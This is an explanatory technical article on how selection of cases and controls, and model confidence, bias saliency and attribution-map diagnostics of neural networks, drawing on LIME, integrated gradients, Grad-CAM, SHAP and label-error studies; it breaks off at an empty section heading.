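# Choosing control examples for saliency and attribution diagnostics of neural networks

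## What an attribution map measures and why it needs a comparison

An attribution map scores each part of a neural network's input by how much it contributed to one of the network's outputs. The parts may be pixels or patches of an image, or the tokens (words and word fragments) of a text. For an image, the scores form a heat map, usually called a saliency map. People who debug networks use these maps to investigate why a model made a mistake, or whether it depends on something irrelevant in the input. What they find depends on which examples they inspect. A case is an example they inspect because it shows the behaviour under investigation, usually an error. A control is another example, map or model that they compare with the case.

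### The wolf and husky study

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the attribution method LIME, contains a well-known diagnosis of this kind. LIME divides an image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of patches, records the predicted probability each time, and fits a linear model to the results. The patches with the largest weights make up the explanation.

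To build a classifier with a known fault, the team hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. Snow is a shortcut feature here because it predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the task. The paper says explicitly that the team made the classifier bad on purpose, though the story is sometimes told as an accident. In an account from UC Irvine of a talk by Singh, a student built a classifier in a few hours and it seemed to work at first.

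The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw a balanced set of ten test predictions without explanations. The classifier got eight right, but it labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky on snow "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions again. Three independent evaluators decided by majority whether each student had named snow, the background or something equivalent. After the students saw the explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow or an equivalent rose from 12 to 25.

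Much of this result came from the choice of photographs rather than from the maps. In the eight correct predictions, every wolf has snow behind it and no other animal does, so "it recognises wolves" and "it recognises snow" fit equally well. Only the two exceptions distinguish these hypotheses, because the snow rule accounts for all ten predictions and the animal rule for eight. Twelve students had already named snow before they saw any maps. If the team had drawn ten photographs at random from a collection like the training set, there would have been no exceptions, because snow and wolves always went together in that collection.

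The maps probably added something, since the number of students who named snow rose from 12 to 25 after they saw the maps. But the paper describes no group that looked at the ten photographs twice without maps, and no group that saw maps for only the eight correct predictions. It is therefore hard to say how much of the rise came from the maps and how much came from a second look at two very informative errors.

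Ribeiro and colleagues recognized that the choice of examples, which they call the "pick step", matters. In a separate experiment, they compared two selection rules, meaning stated procedures for choosing which examples to inspect. Crowd workers, 100 in each condition, had to choose which of two text classifiers would do better in the real world. They chose correctly more often when an algorithm had picked documents to cover many important words without repetition than when the documents were chosen at random.

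### Logits, confidence and the explained quantity

An image classifier ends by computing one number for each class, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If S_c is the logit of class c, then

P_c = exp(S_c) / (sum of exp(S_k) over all classes k).

The exponentials make every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to 1. Confidence is the probability that a model gives to its own predicted class. A language model applies softmax to the tokens of its vocabulary instead of classes. A photograph in the LIME paper shows an acoustic guitar and a dog. The Inception network gave "electric guitar" 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21, so its confidence in its wrong answer was 0.32. Since softmax depends only on the differences between logits, these probabilities imply that the electric guitar's logit exceeded the acoustic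 guitar's by ln(0.32/0.24), or about 0.29.

Suppose a toy model has two inputs, *a* for the presence of a dog-like animal and *s* for snow, each between 0 and 1. Its wolf logit is 2a + 2s and its husky logit is 2a − s + 1. For an animal on snow (a = s = 1), the logits are 4 and 2, and softmax gives "wolf" a probability of 0.88. Without snow, the logits are 2 and 3, and the model predicts "husky" with a probability of 0.73. Like the classifier in the study, this model cannot distinguish wolves from huskies, because *a* contributes equally to both logits.

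Every attribution map accounts for a single number, the explained quantity, and there are several candidates even for one photograph. For the animal on snow they include:

- the wolf logit, which is 4;
- the wolf probability, 0.88;
- the difference between the wolf and husky logits, 2;
- the loss, the penalty that training seeks to reduce. In its usual form it is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class: 0.13 if the animal is a wolf, 2.13 if it is a husky.

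These quantities can have different maps. Raising either *a* or *s* from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the wolf logit, so a map of that logit divides the credit evenly between animal and snow. The logit difference is 3s − 1, which does not depend on *a*, so a map of the difference gives all the credit to snow. Both maps are correct. The first shows what raised the score for "wolf", and the second shows what favoured "wolf" over "husky". Someone investigating a husky labelled as a wolf presumably wants the second.

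Attribution methods differ in which model output they explain. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses logits. The reason it gives concerns a companion technique that generates an image to maximise a class. If that technique maximised the class's probability, it could succeed merely by lowering the scores of the other classes. LIME, by contrast, explains a probability. Two published heat maps may therefore explain different numbers, and confidence affects those numbers differently.

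### How the common methods compute a map

The *input gradient* is the method of Simonyan and colleagues. It takes the derivative of the explained quantity with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast that quantity would change if the pixel changed slightly. For a colour image, they kept the largest absolute derivative among the three colour channels at each pixel. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network.

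*Gradient times input* multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. The product estimates how much that value adds to the score compared with zero, whereas the gradient alone measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in the feature. The two can rank features differently. If a score is 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ and the input is (1, 10), the gradient is (2, 0.5), so the first feature ranks higher, but gradient times input is (2, 5), so the second ranks higher.

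Both can fail where a function has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

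Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, needs a reference input, often called a baseline, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the actual input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × (average of ∂f/∂x_i between x′ and x).

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance, 2, gives x a score of 1, the full change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the reference by observing that people who blame a cause for an outcome implicitly compare that outcome with what would have happened without the cause.

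*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on the last convolutional layer of an image network, where each channel holds a grid of activations. It averages the gradient of the class logit over each channel's grid to get one weight per channel, adds up the channels using those weights, and sets negative results to zero. If two channels have weights 0.5 and −0.2, a position with activations 4 and 3 scores 1.4, while a position with activations 0 and 5 comes to −1 and shows as 0. The map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the VGG and AlexNet networks, and by design it leaves out evidence against the class.

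*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it back layer by layer, keeping the total constant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the basic rule, in which each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has relevance 6 and two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to it, they receive 4 and 2. Variants add a small constant to the denominator because the division becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel.

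*SHAP* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*) starts from a base value, the model's average output over a background set of inputs, and then reveals the features one at a time. A feature's score is the change in the expected output when its value is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. For a linear model with independent features, the score is the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its background average. In the toy model, snow has weight 3 in the logit difference. With the same model and the same photograph of an animal on snow, the snow scores 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5 if half the background images have snow, and 3 × (1 − 1) = 0 if all of them do.

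So the formula already contains a comparison, whether or not the investigator thinks about it. Lundberg and Lee interpret even LRP, which requires no reference input, as a comparison with a network whose activations are all zero. Sarpong and Commey illustrate how the reference affects attribution with f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients assigns ½ to each feature when the reference is (0, 0), but 0 to the first and 1 to the second when the reference is (1, 0). They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

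### Region share

Comparing maps across examples requires a number. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) uses the fraction of a map's total absolute attribution that falls in a chosen region, here called region share. In the toy model's example of the animal on snow, gradient times input gives scores for the wolf logit of 2 for the animal and 2 for the snow, so the snow's share is 2/4, or 50%. For the husky logit, the scores are 2 and −1, and the snow's share is 1/3 because the absolute value counts evidence against a class as well as evidence for it. For the logit difference, the animal's scores cancel, so the snow's share is 100%.

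A region's share of the attribution is hard to interpret without knowing the region's size. A map of random scores gives a region, on average, a share equal to its area, so chance alone would give 40% to a patch of snow that fills 40% of the picture. Zhou and colleagues encountered this problem with text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones, so that only the articles could predict the label. Their network reached over 97% accuracy. They then tested its attention weights, which the network uses to combine the words and which some researchers read as attributions. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, although the network depended on them. A low share therefore does not establish that a model ignores a feature.

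Their image experiments gave a milder version of the same result. They trained networks in which only an artificial alteration, such as a watermark or a blurred region, predicted the label, so nearly all of the attribution should have fallen on the altered region. None of the five methods they tried came consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution on altered regions that covered an average of 40% of the image.

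### Why one map is not enough

Suppose an investigator collects photographs of huskies that a model has labelled as wolves, and the attribution maps highlight snow. The maps are some evidence that the model relies on snow, but none that snow matters especially for the errors, because maps for correctly labelled photographs might highlight snow just as strongly.

In the toy model, for example, a wolf on snow and a husky on snow have the same inputs, a = s = 1, and therefore the same logits, confidence and map, even though one prediction is correct and the other is wrong. The maps can't differ because a map of a logit, a probability or a logit difference depends on the network, the input and the chosen classes, but not on the true label. A map of the loss does use the true label. In the errors, unlike the successes, the background disagrees with the animal, and an investigator learns this by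 comparing the two groups.

In an invented example, the snow's average share of the attribution is 60% over twenty errors. If it is also 60% over comparable correct predictions, the model may rely on snow everywhere, and the errors are the cases where that fails. If it is 25% over the correct predictions, the higher share in the errors needs explaining. If snow fills 60% of the area in all of these photographs, the maps have so far provided no evidence about snow.

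Attribution maps can also miss a feature whose absence determines the prediction. The toy model labels a wolf without snow as a husky because the snow is missing, yet gradient times input gives snow a score of 3 × 0 = 0, and the map of the logit difference is blank. SHAP, with snow in half the background images, gives snow a score of −1.5, which reflects its absence. Zhou and colleagues found that saliency maps of trained networks often picked up the presence of a watermark better than its absence. One of the two exceptions in the wolf and husky study was also a wolf without snow labeled as a husky.

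A highlighted region may not be specific to the class being explained. Selvaraju and colleagues applied guided backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass, to a picture of a cat and a dog. The maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical. Someone who saw only the "cat" map could easily have read it as the model's evidence for a cat.

Researchers nevertheless draw conclusions from maps without further tests. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed papers on game-playing networks and found 46 claims, in 11 papers, that rested on saliency maps. Only 3 of the claims came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. They also tested a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. According to this claim, networks learn to aim the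 ball at a "tunnel" through the wall of bricks. The map of an ordinary frame did highlight the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks, which moved the tunnel to the other side, the highlighting did not follow it, even when they mirrored the ball and paddle as well. The original map was compatible with aiming at tunnels, but comparing it with maps of the altered frames showed that this explanation does not hold for tunnels in general.

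The control an investigator needs depends on the claim. Correctly classified examples can help show whether a pattern is specific to errors, but not whether it reflects anything the network has learned. The table lists the main types of control, with an example of each for a model that labels a husky on snow as a wolf.

| Control | For the husky on snow | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified examples | Maps of wolves on snow that the model labels correctly | Does the pattern distinguish errors from successes? |
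| Random examples | Maps of photographs drawn at random from the whole dataset | Is the pattern more common among the cases than in the data at large? |
| Random maps or models | A map of random scores, or a map from a network with random weights | Would the region stand out as much without anything the network has learned? |
| Altered copies | The same photograph with grass in place of the snow | Does the output change when the suspected feature changes? |
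| Contrasts inside the formula | A different reference input, or the wolf logit minus the husky logit | Compared with which input, or which other answer, does the feature count? |

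## How ranking by confidence biases the sample of examples

Most models make far more errors than anyone will inspect, so investigators have to choose which errors to compare with controls. The usual selection rules favour high-confidence errors, which biases the sample whenever confidence depends on the cause of the error. Causes that tend to produce high-confidence errors will then look more common than they are.

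### Common selection rules

Investigators commonly choose errors in one of these ways:

- They sort the errors by confidence and inspect those at the top.
- They sort the examples by loss and inspect those with the highest.
- They set a threshold, such as a confidence of 0.9, and inspect some or all of the errors above it.
- They pick examples by hand to illustrate a point.

With two classes, sorting errors by confidence and sorting them by loss give the same order, because the two class probabilities sum to 1. With more classes, the orders can differ. An error with confidence 0.95 and a true-class probability of 0.04 has a loss of 3.2. An error with confidence 0.50 and a true-class probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, so it ranks higher by loss but lower by confidence. For a language model, investigators can also set the threshold on the gap between two logits.

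Software makes some of these rules convenient. *Interpretation of Predictions*, a documentation page for the machine-learning library fastai, describes a function, plot_top_losses, that displays the examples with the largest losses by default. The sample code plots the top nine. Users can also choose the smallest losses or a range further down the ranking. In a forum post, *What happened to heatmaps for plot_top_losses in fastai v2?*, a user recalls an option that drew heat maps for these images, which let a single command select the examples and produce their saliency maps. The user reports that the option seems to be missing from version 2.

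A tutorial for OpenVINO, a toolkit for running neural networks, illustrates hand-picking. It shows maps for 18 photographs from a collection of 12,954 photographs of dogs, under four headings: correct with high confidence, correct with low confidence, wrong with high confidence, and two competing predictions. The eight photographs under "wrong with high confidence" have confidences from 0.78 to 0.98. The only other error shown, under competing predictions, is a golden retriever that the model called a Labrador with confidence 0.57. The tutorial concludes that the model is well trained and confuses classes only because of awkward shooting conditions or a second object in the picture. Nine hand-picked errors can't rule out other causes, and the tutorial gives no count of the model's errors on the whole collection.

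### A watermark among 1,000 errors

To see how large the bias can be, suppose a classifier has made 1,000 false positives, each time reporting a class that was absent from the picture. A watermark caused 150 of them, and other things caused the remaining 850. The watermark tends to make the model very confident.

| | Confidence above 0.95 | Confidence 0.95 or lower | All false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
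| Watermark | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Other causes | 17 | 833 | 850 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |
| Watermark's share | 84% | 7% | 15% |

Someone who inspects only the top group will find that the watermark explains 84% of the errors there, although it explains only 15% of all errors. The shares differ because 60% of the watermark errors pass the threshold (90 of 150), compared with 2% of the other errors (17 of 850), which makes a watermark error 30 times as likely to be inspected.

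A short list can be even more misleading. If the order within the top group is unrelated to the cause of the error, the top nine errors will include between seven and eight watermark errors on average. About one time in five, all nine will be watermark errors, and the investigator will see no sign of other causes.

Ranking by confidence can also make a common cause of error look rare. Suppose that blur caused 300 of the 850 other errors, but only 3 of those 300 have confidence above 0.95 because blur lowers the model's confidence. Blur then causes twice as many errors as the watermark but accounts for less than 3% of the top group.

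Even if every attribution map in the top group correctly highlighted the watermark, the investigator would still get the proportion wrong. Map quality can also vary with confidence. On chest X-rays, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) found a positive correlation between model confidence and how well Grad-CAM located the disease, so the most confident examples may also have unusually clear maps.

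### Estimating how common a cause is

The simplest fix is to draw errors at random from all 1,000. But a random sample of 100 will contain only about 11 of the confident errors, which the investigator may most want to study. Stratified sampling solves this problem. The investigator divides the errors into groups (strata) by confidence, draws a random sample from each, and weights each result by the size of its stratum.

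Suppose they inspect 50 errors from each confidence group. On average they will find 42 watermark errors in the top sample and between three and four in the other. Adding the two samples together without weights would give about 45%, which is still badly wrong, because the investigator has looked at almost half of the top group and only one in eighteen of the remaining errors. With weights, the estimate is

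(107/1,000) × 84.1% + (893/1,000) × 6.7% = 9% + 6% = 15%.

Each inspected error from the top group stands for 107/50, or about 2.1, errors, and each one from the lower group stands for about 17.9.

The estimate depends on which errors are sampled. If the top sample contains 42 watermark errors, the estimate is 14% when the lower sample contains three and 18% when it contains five. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true figure, is about 3 percentage points here. Nearly all of it comes from the lower group, because that group holds most of the errors. Inspecting 20 confident errors and 80 others would reduce the standard error to about 2.5 points. A plain random sample of 100 has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the investigator can inspect many more confident errors than a random sample would include without losing precision.

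The weights work only if every error had some chance of being sampled. If an investigator inspects nothing below 0.95 confidence, no weighting can recover information about the errors there. The method also assumes that the investigator can tell what caused each inspected error, which a saliency map alone does not establish.

Sampling may be unnecessary when measuring a region's share of the attribution in a map. A program can calculate the watermark's share for all 1,000 errors and compare its distribution across confidence levels. *Shared Interest* (2022) takes a similar approach, with metrics that let analysts sort, rank and aggregate examples by how the model's behaviour aligns with human decision-making.

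### Wrong labels among the confident errors

Some apparent errors are correct predictions on mislabelled examples. These tend to rank at the top by confidence, because a model that recognises an easy picture will be confident, and the wrong label makes its correct answer count as an error.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 test images have wrong labels. The model recognises the object in 90 of these, 70 of them with confidence above 0.95. It also makes 500 real errors, 30 of them above 0.95. Wrong labels affect 1% of the images but account for 15% of the apparent errors (90 of 590) and 70% of the confident ones (70 of 100).

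The best evidence on real datasets comes from Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. For each example, they took the probability a model gave to the existing label and subtracted the highest probability it gave to any other label. If an image is labeled "beagle" and the model gives "beagle" a probability of 0.02 and "bannister" 0.95, the difference is −0.93. They estimated how many wrong labels each dataset contained and flagged that number of examples, starting with the lowest differences. Five crowd workers reviewed each of the flagged examples that the team checked, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it.

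On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, this procedure flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 validation images. The workers rejected the existing label for 2,916 of them, which is 54% of the flagged images and about 6% of the whole set. They rejected the labels of 20% of flagged examples in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and 88% in 20news, a collection of newsgroup posts. The workers did not check the unflagged images, so 6% is a lower bound for ImageNet, and the results don't show exactly how strongly the ranking concentrates wrong labels. The procedure ranks examples by disagreement with the label, which is close to ranking errors by confidence but not identical.

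This matters for saliency maps because the predicted object may really be in the picture. Among the flagged ImageNet images, a majority of workers chose the model's suggested class over the existing label in 1,428 cases and saw both classes in another 597, together 37% of the flagged images. For such an image, a good map of the predicted class should highlight a real object of that class. An investigator who trusts the labels may conclude that the model used the right region but misclassified the object there, when it had classified that object correctly. Several of the confident errors in the OpenVINO tutorial seem to be of this kind. The model predicted "bannister", "quilt", "car mirror" or "dogsled" for pictures that contained both that object and a dog, and the tutorial mentions a labelling error as a possible explanation.

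Sorting examples by loss turns up wrong labels often enough that people use it to find them. In the forum post *Jupyter plugin to fix mislabeled data*, a fastai user reports that many of the top-loss "errors" in their dataset were mislabelled. *Clean labels using your model's loss*, a tutorial for the data-labelling tool Argilla, uses the same method to find more than 50 wrong labels in the training set of AG News, a collection of news articles. These are an anecdote and a demonstration, and neither gives a rate that would apply to other data.

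Attribution maps are little help in spotting wrong labels. A map of a logit or a probability does not depend on the label, so the investigator has to notice that the highlighted object fits the prediction better than the label. Wrong labels in the training data are a different problem because they can change the model. According to a peer review published by NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, one paper tried 15 attribution methods on four kinds of bug and found that most could reveal a spurious correlation in the training data but not mislabelled training examples.

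Someone has to check the labels of the chosen errors before anyone interprets the maps, preferably without seeing the model's answer. Automatically discarding every confident disagreement would be a mistake, because some are real and interesting errors by the model. Northcutt and colleagues show examples where the model disagreed strongly with a correct label, including a photograph cropped to part of an old sewing machine and a view of a runway from inside an aeroplane's cockpit.

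### Regression to the mean

Examples chosen for their extreme scores tend to score less extremely when measured again. A high score usually comes partly from something stable about the example and partly from luck. Choosing the highest scores favours examples that were lucky, and that luck does not carry over to the next measurement.

Suppose a model gets 400 photographs wrong, and still gets them all wrong when an engineer retrains it from a different random start. Half of the photographs have a stable confidence of 0.6 and half have 0.8, and each training run randomly adds or subtracts 0.1 for each photograph. In the first run, about 100 photographs score 0.9, all of which have a stable confidence of 0.8 and happened to gain 0.1. In the second run, about half of these gain 0.1 again and half lose 0.1, so their average falls to about 0.8. The 100 or so photographs that scored 0.5 rise to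 an average of about 0.6. The model's average confidence over all 400 photographs is about 0.7 in both runs.

When the two sets of scores have the same mean and spread and the relationship between them is linear, the expected second score is

mean + r × (first score − mean),

where r is the correlation between the two runs. In the example r is 0.5, and 0.7 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7) gives 0.8. If r is 1, nothing regresses. This is the case for someone who runs the same fixed network on the same picture twice. The effect appears with a new training run, a different model, or a map from a method with a random element, such as LIME.

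An engineer could easily mistake this for an improvement. Suppose they select the 100 most confident errors, retrain the model with a supposed fix, and find that confidence on those errors has fallen from 0.9 to 0.8. In the example above, the same fall happens without a fix. To tell whether the fix helped, the engineer could retrain the model once without it and see how far confidence falls on the same 100 errors. They could also choose the errors using one training run and take the "before" measurement from another.

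The same issue arises when researchers use selected maps to compare two models. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022), in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, studied classifiers that rely on artefacts such as rulers in photographs of skin lesions. They compared ordinary training with GroupDRO, which minimises the loss on the worst-performing group of examples instead of the average loss. They show maps for three malignant cases, which they call "cherry-picked", that one of the models had misclassified while focusing on an artefact. In two cases, GroupDRO moved the focus from the artefact to the lesion, and in the third it did the opposite. They write that such reversals are considerably less frequent but give no count.

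If researchers choose images because the first model failed on them, a second model will tend to do better on those images even if it is no better overall. Bissoto and colleagues reduced this problem by letting the selection include images that either model got wrong. Their stronger evidence comes from a whole test set in which the artefacts pointed to the wrong diagnosis. On that set, the probability that a model ranked a random melanoma above a random benign lesion was 0.58 with ordinary training and 0.68 with GroupDRO. The three sets of maps illustrate this difference but add little evidence for it.

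### Evidence on selective showing

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. Among the 47 that compared maps with no maps, in at least one condition or measure, 55% found that maps helped performance, 30% found that they hurt it and 70% found no effect. The evidence of benefit was most consistent when people had to find a bug or bias in a model.

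But Müller warns about cherry-picking in the same place. *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, by Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), reports that AI experts who had found an apparent problem in a few examples sometimes stopped looking for others, which left it unclear whether the problem affected the whole dataset. Participants also tended to assume that features highlighted in correct predictions were relevant and that those highlighted in incorrect ones were irrelevant. Someone who looks only at confident errors could easily make both mistakes, by stopping after the ninth watermark and by assuming that the watermark is a feature of errors alone.

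This is fairly limited evidence about selection rules themselves. Müller does not treat experimenters' choice of images as a separate influence on the results. Ribeiro and colleagues' comparison of two selection rules remains the most direct experiment.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gives stronger evidence that extreme examples can mislead careful people. The paper investigated single neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model. Researchers usually interpret a neuron by looking for a pattern in the sentences that activate it most strongly. For one neuron, this pattern changed with the collection the sentences came from. The top sentences from Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels suggested a third pattern.

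The team then tested how general this was. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained a neuron's top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 14% of the random sets, so the top sentences mostly did resemble each other. But the neurons had on average 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets from random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a neuron has a single meaning, because an arbitrary mixture produces one about as often.

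Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and to share a topic. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the topic at the far end differs between collections. A few unusual sentences appeared in the top ten for many neurons, but the illusion persisted when the team excluded the most distant 10% of sentences.

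Bolukbasi and colleagues studied neuron activations in one model, not errors or attribution maps. Still, a list of the most confident errors is built the same way as a list of top-activating sentences. If several errors are near-duplicates from the same hospital or photographer, they may share a pattern that has little to do with why the model errs elsewhere. The remedy they recommend, repeating the analysis on several datasets, applies here too.

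They also looked beyond the top ten, dividing the sentences into five equal groups by activation and checking whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word combinations showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four collections. Someone investigating errors could use five confidence bands in the same way to learn whether the watermark becomes steadily more common as confidence rises or appears only in the top band.

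### When ranking by confidence is useful

Ranking by confidence is a good way to search for failures that nobody has thought of. In the watermark example, a random sample of 20 errors contains three watermark errors on average, which an investigator might overlook. A sample of 20 from the top group contains about 17. According to *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), engineers who notice several cases that surprise them for a similar reason can generalise from them to a larger weakness in the model. Such repetition is easier to see when a ranking puts similar failures next to each other.

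The advantage can be large for rare causes. Suppose a small logo caused 10 of the 1,000 errors, and 6 of those have confidence above 0.95. A random sample of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one logo error if drawn from all the errors, and a 72% chance if drawn from the top group. The advantage reverses for a cause that lowers the model's confidence, so a thorough search would also include some low-confidence errors.

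Confident errors may also be the ones that matter most. Suppose a clinic accepts a model's answer automatically when confidence exceeds 0.95 and sends every other case to a doctor. No doctor then reviews the 107 errors in the top group, and the watermark causes 84% of them. The clinic is right to use that figure when deciding what to fix first, but it would be wrong to quote it as the watermark's share of all the model's errors.

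## How confidence changes the map itself

Two photographs can have quite different maps because the model is more confident about one of them, even if it uses the same features in the same way in both. The difference depends on the quantity being explained and on the attribution method, and its direction can reverse from one method to another.

### Gradients of a probability

Some implementations of Grad-CAM explain a probability instead of a logit (Lerma and Lucas, 2023, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*). Anyone who runs someone else's code therefore has to check which one it explains.

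The two are related through the softmax function. As before, S_k is the logit of class k and P_k its probability, and ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of derivatives with respect to all the inputs. If the logit of class c rises slightly, P_c rises at the rate P_c(1 − P_c). If the logit of another class k rises, P_c falls at the rate P_c × P_k. Adding up these effects gives the formula that Lerma and Lucas derive:

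∇P_c = P_c × (∇S_c − sum of P_k∇S_k over all classes k).

With two classes, and p for the probability of the first, this becomes

∇p = p(1 − p) × (∇S_1 − ∇S_2).

With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit difference. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.24 at p = 0.6 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so the more confident prediction has a map about 24 times fainter even if the logits respond to the input in the same way.

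In the toy model of wolves and huskies, the logit difference is 3s − 1, so its gradient for snow is 3 in every photograph. When snow covers the whole background (s = 1), the model predicts "wolf" with a probability of 0.88, and the gradient of that probability for snow is 0.31. When snow covers half the background (s = 0.5), the probability is 0.62 and the gradient is 0.71. Both gradients are correct, because a little more snow would change the probability more in the second photograph. But the larger gradient does not mean that the model has a stronger rule about snow there.

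With more than two classes, confidence can change the pattern of the map as well as its size. The general formula is equivalent to

∇P_c = P_c × (sum of P_k(∇S_c − ∇S_k) over the other classes k),

and *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same relation for Grad-CAM maps before negative results become zero. The map of a probability is thus a mixture of comparisons between the predicted class and each of its rivals, and the likelier rivals count for more.

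Suppose the toy model had a third class, "arctic fox", whose logit rises by 3 with snow, while the wolf's rises by 2 and the husky's falls by 1. If one photograph gives "wolf" a probability of 0.6, "husky" 0.3 and "fox" 0.1, snow gets a score of 0.6 × (0.3 × 3 − 0.1 × 1) = 0.48. If a second photograph gives "husky" 0.1 and "fox" 0.3 instead, snow gets 0.6 × (0.1 × 3 − 0.3 × 1) = 0. Snow disappears from the second map even though the confidence is 0.6 in both photographs and every logit responds to snow in the same way.

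### Gradients of the loss

For the usual loss, minus the logarithm of the true class's probability, Lerma and Lucas show that the derivative with respect to each logit is P_k − y_k, where y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is therefore

(p − y) × (∇S_1 − ∇S_2),

where p is the probability of the first class and y is 1 if that class is the true one. The size of the factor, |p − y|, is 0.99 for an error that the model makes with 99% confidence and 0.01 for a correct answer with the same confidence. All else being equal, the map of the error is 99 times stronger.

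In the toy model, a husky on snow and a wolf on snow have identical inputs, but the gradient of the loss for snow is 2.64 for the husky and −0.36 for the wolf. The signs differ because more snow raises the husky's loss and lowers the wolf's, and the sizes differ because the model is wrong about the husky. With two classes, the factor is always above 0.5 for errors and below 0.5 for correct answers. An investigator who compares the raw loss maps of the two groups will therefore tend to find more attribution in the errors, on both relevant and irrelevant features, even if the model uses no shortcut.

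Lerma and Lucas suggest the logarithm of the probability as a third quantity to explain. Using it does not reduce the effect of confidence. With two classes, the factor for the predicted class becomes 1 − p, which is 40 times smaller when p is 0.99 than when it is 0.6. In their preliminary tests, its maps rarely looked different from maps of the probability. This is expected for a plain gradient, because taking the logarithm only divides every score in a map by the same number, P_c.

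### Scores that add up to the output

Integrated gradients behaves differently because its scores for an input x and a reference x′ add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. This holds because, as the input moves from x′ to x, the method attributes each small change in the output to the features that produced it.

Suppose the reference input gives a class a probability of 0.5. The scores then add up to 0.49 for a photograph with a confidence of 0.99 in that class and 0.10 for one with a confidence of 0.6, so in this case the more confident prediction has the stronger map. In the toy model, with a reference of a = s = 0, integrated gradients gives snow a score of 0.61 in the photograph with full snow and 0.35 in the one with half. The plain gradient put the two photographs in the opposite order.

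Comparing total attribution therefore adds no information beyond the outputs, provided that every example has the same reference. If a model's average confidence in the predicted class is 0.9 for correct predictions and 0.7 for errors, the average totals will differ by 0.2, whatever features the model uses. Only the way the total is divided among the features can add information. Region share measures this division, but it uses absolute values, whose sum is not fixed by completeness. For example, scores of 0.5 and −0.1 have a sum of 0.4 but an absolute total of 0.6.

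SHAP scores also add up to the output, minus the base value. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, make a similar point about class activation maps, the method that Grad-CAM generalises. The method applies to networks that end by averaging each channel over the image and taking a weighted sum of the averages. Taking the weighted sum at each position first gives the map, and the average of the map is the logit, apart from a constant. If a map has four cells with values 8, 2, 1 and 1, the logit is 3 plus that constant. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that such a map is not independent evidence about the decision, because it is an exact rearrangement of the class score.

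### Scaling each map to its own maximum

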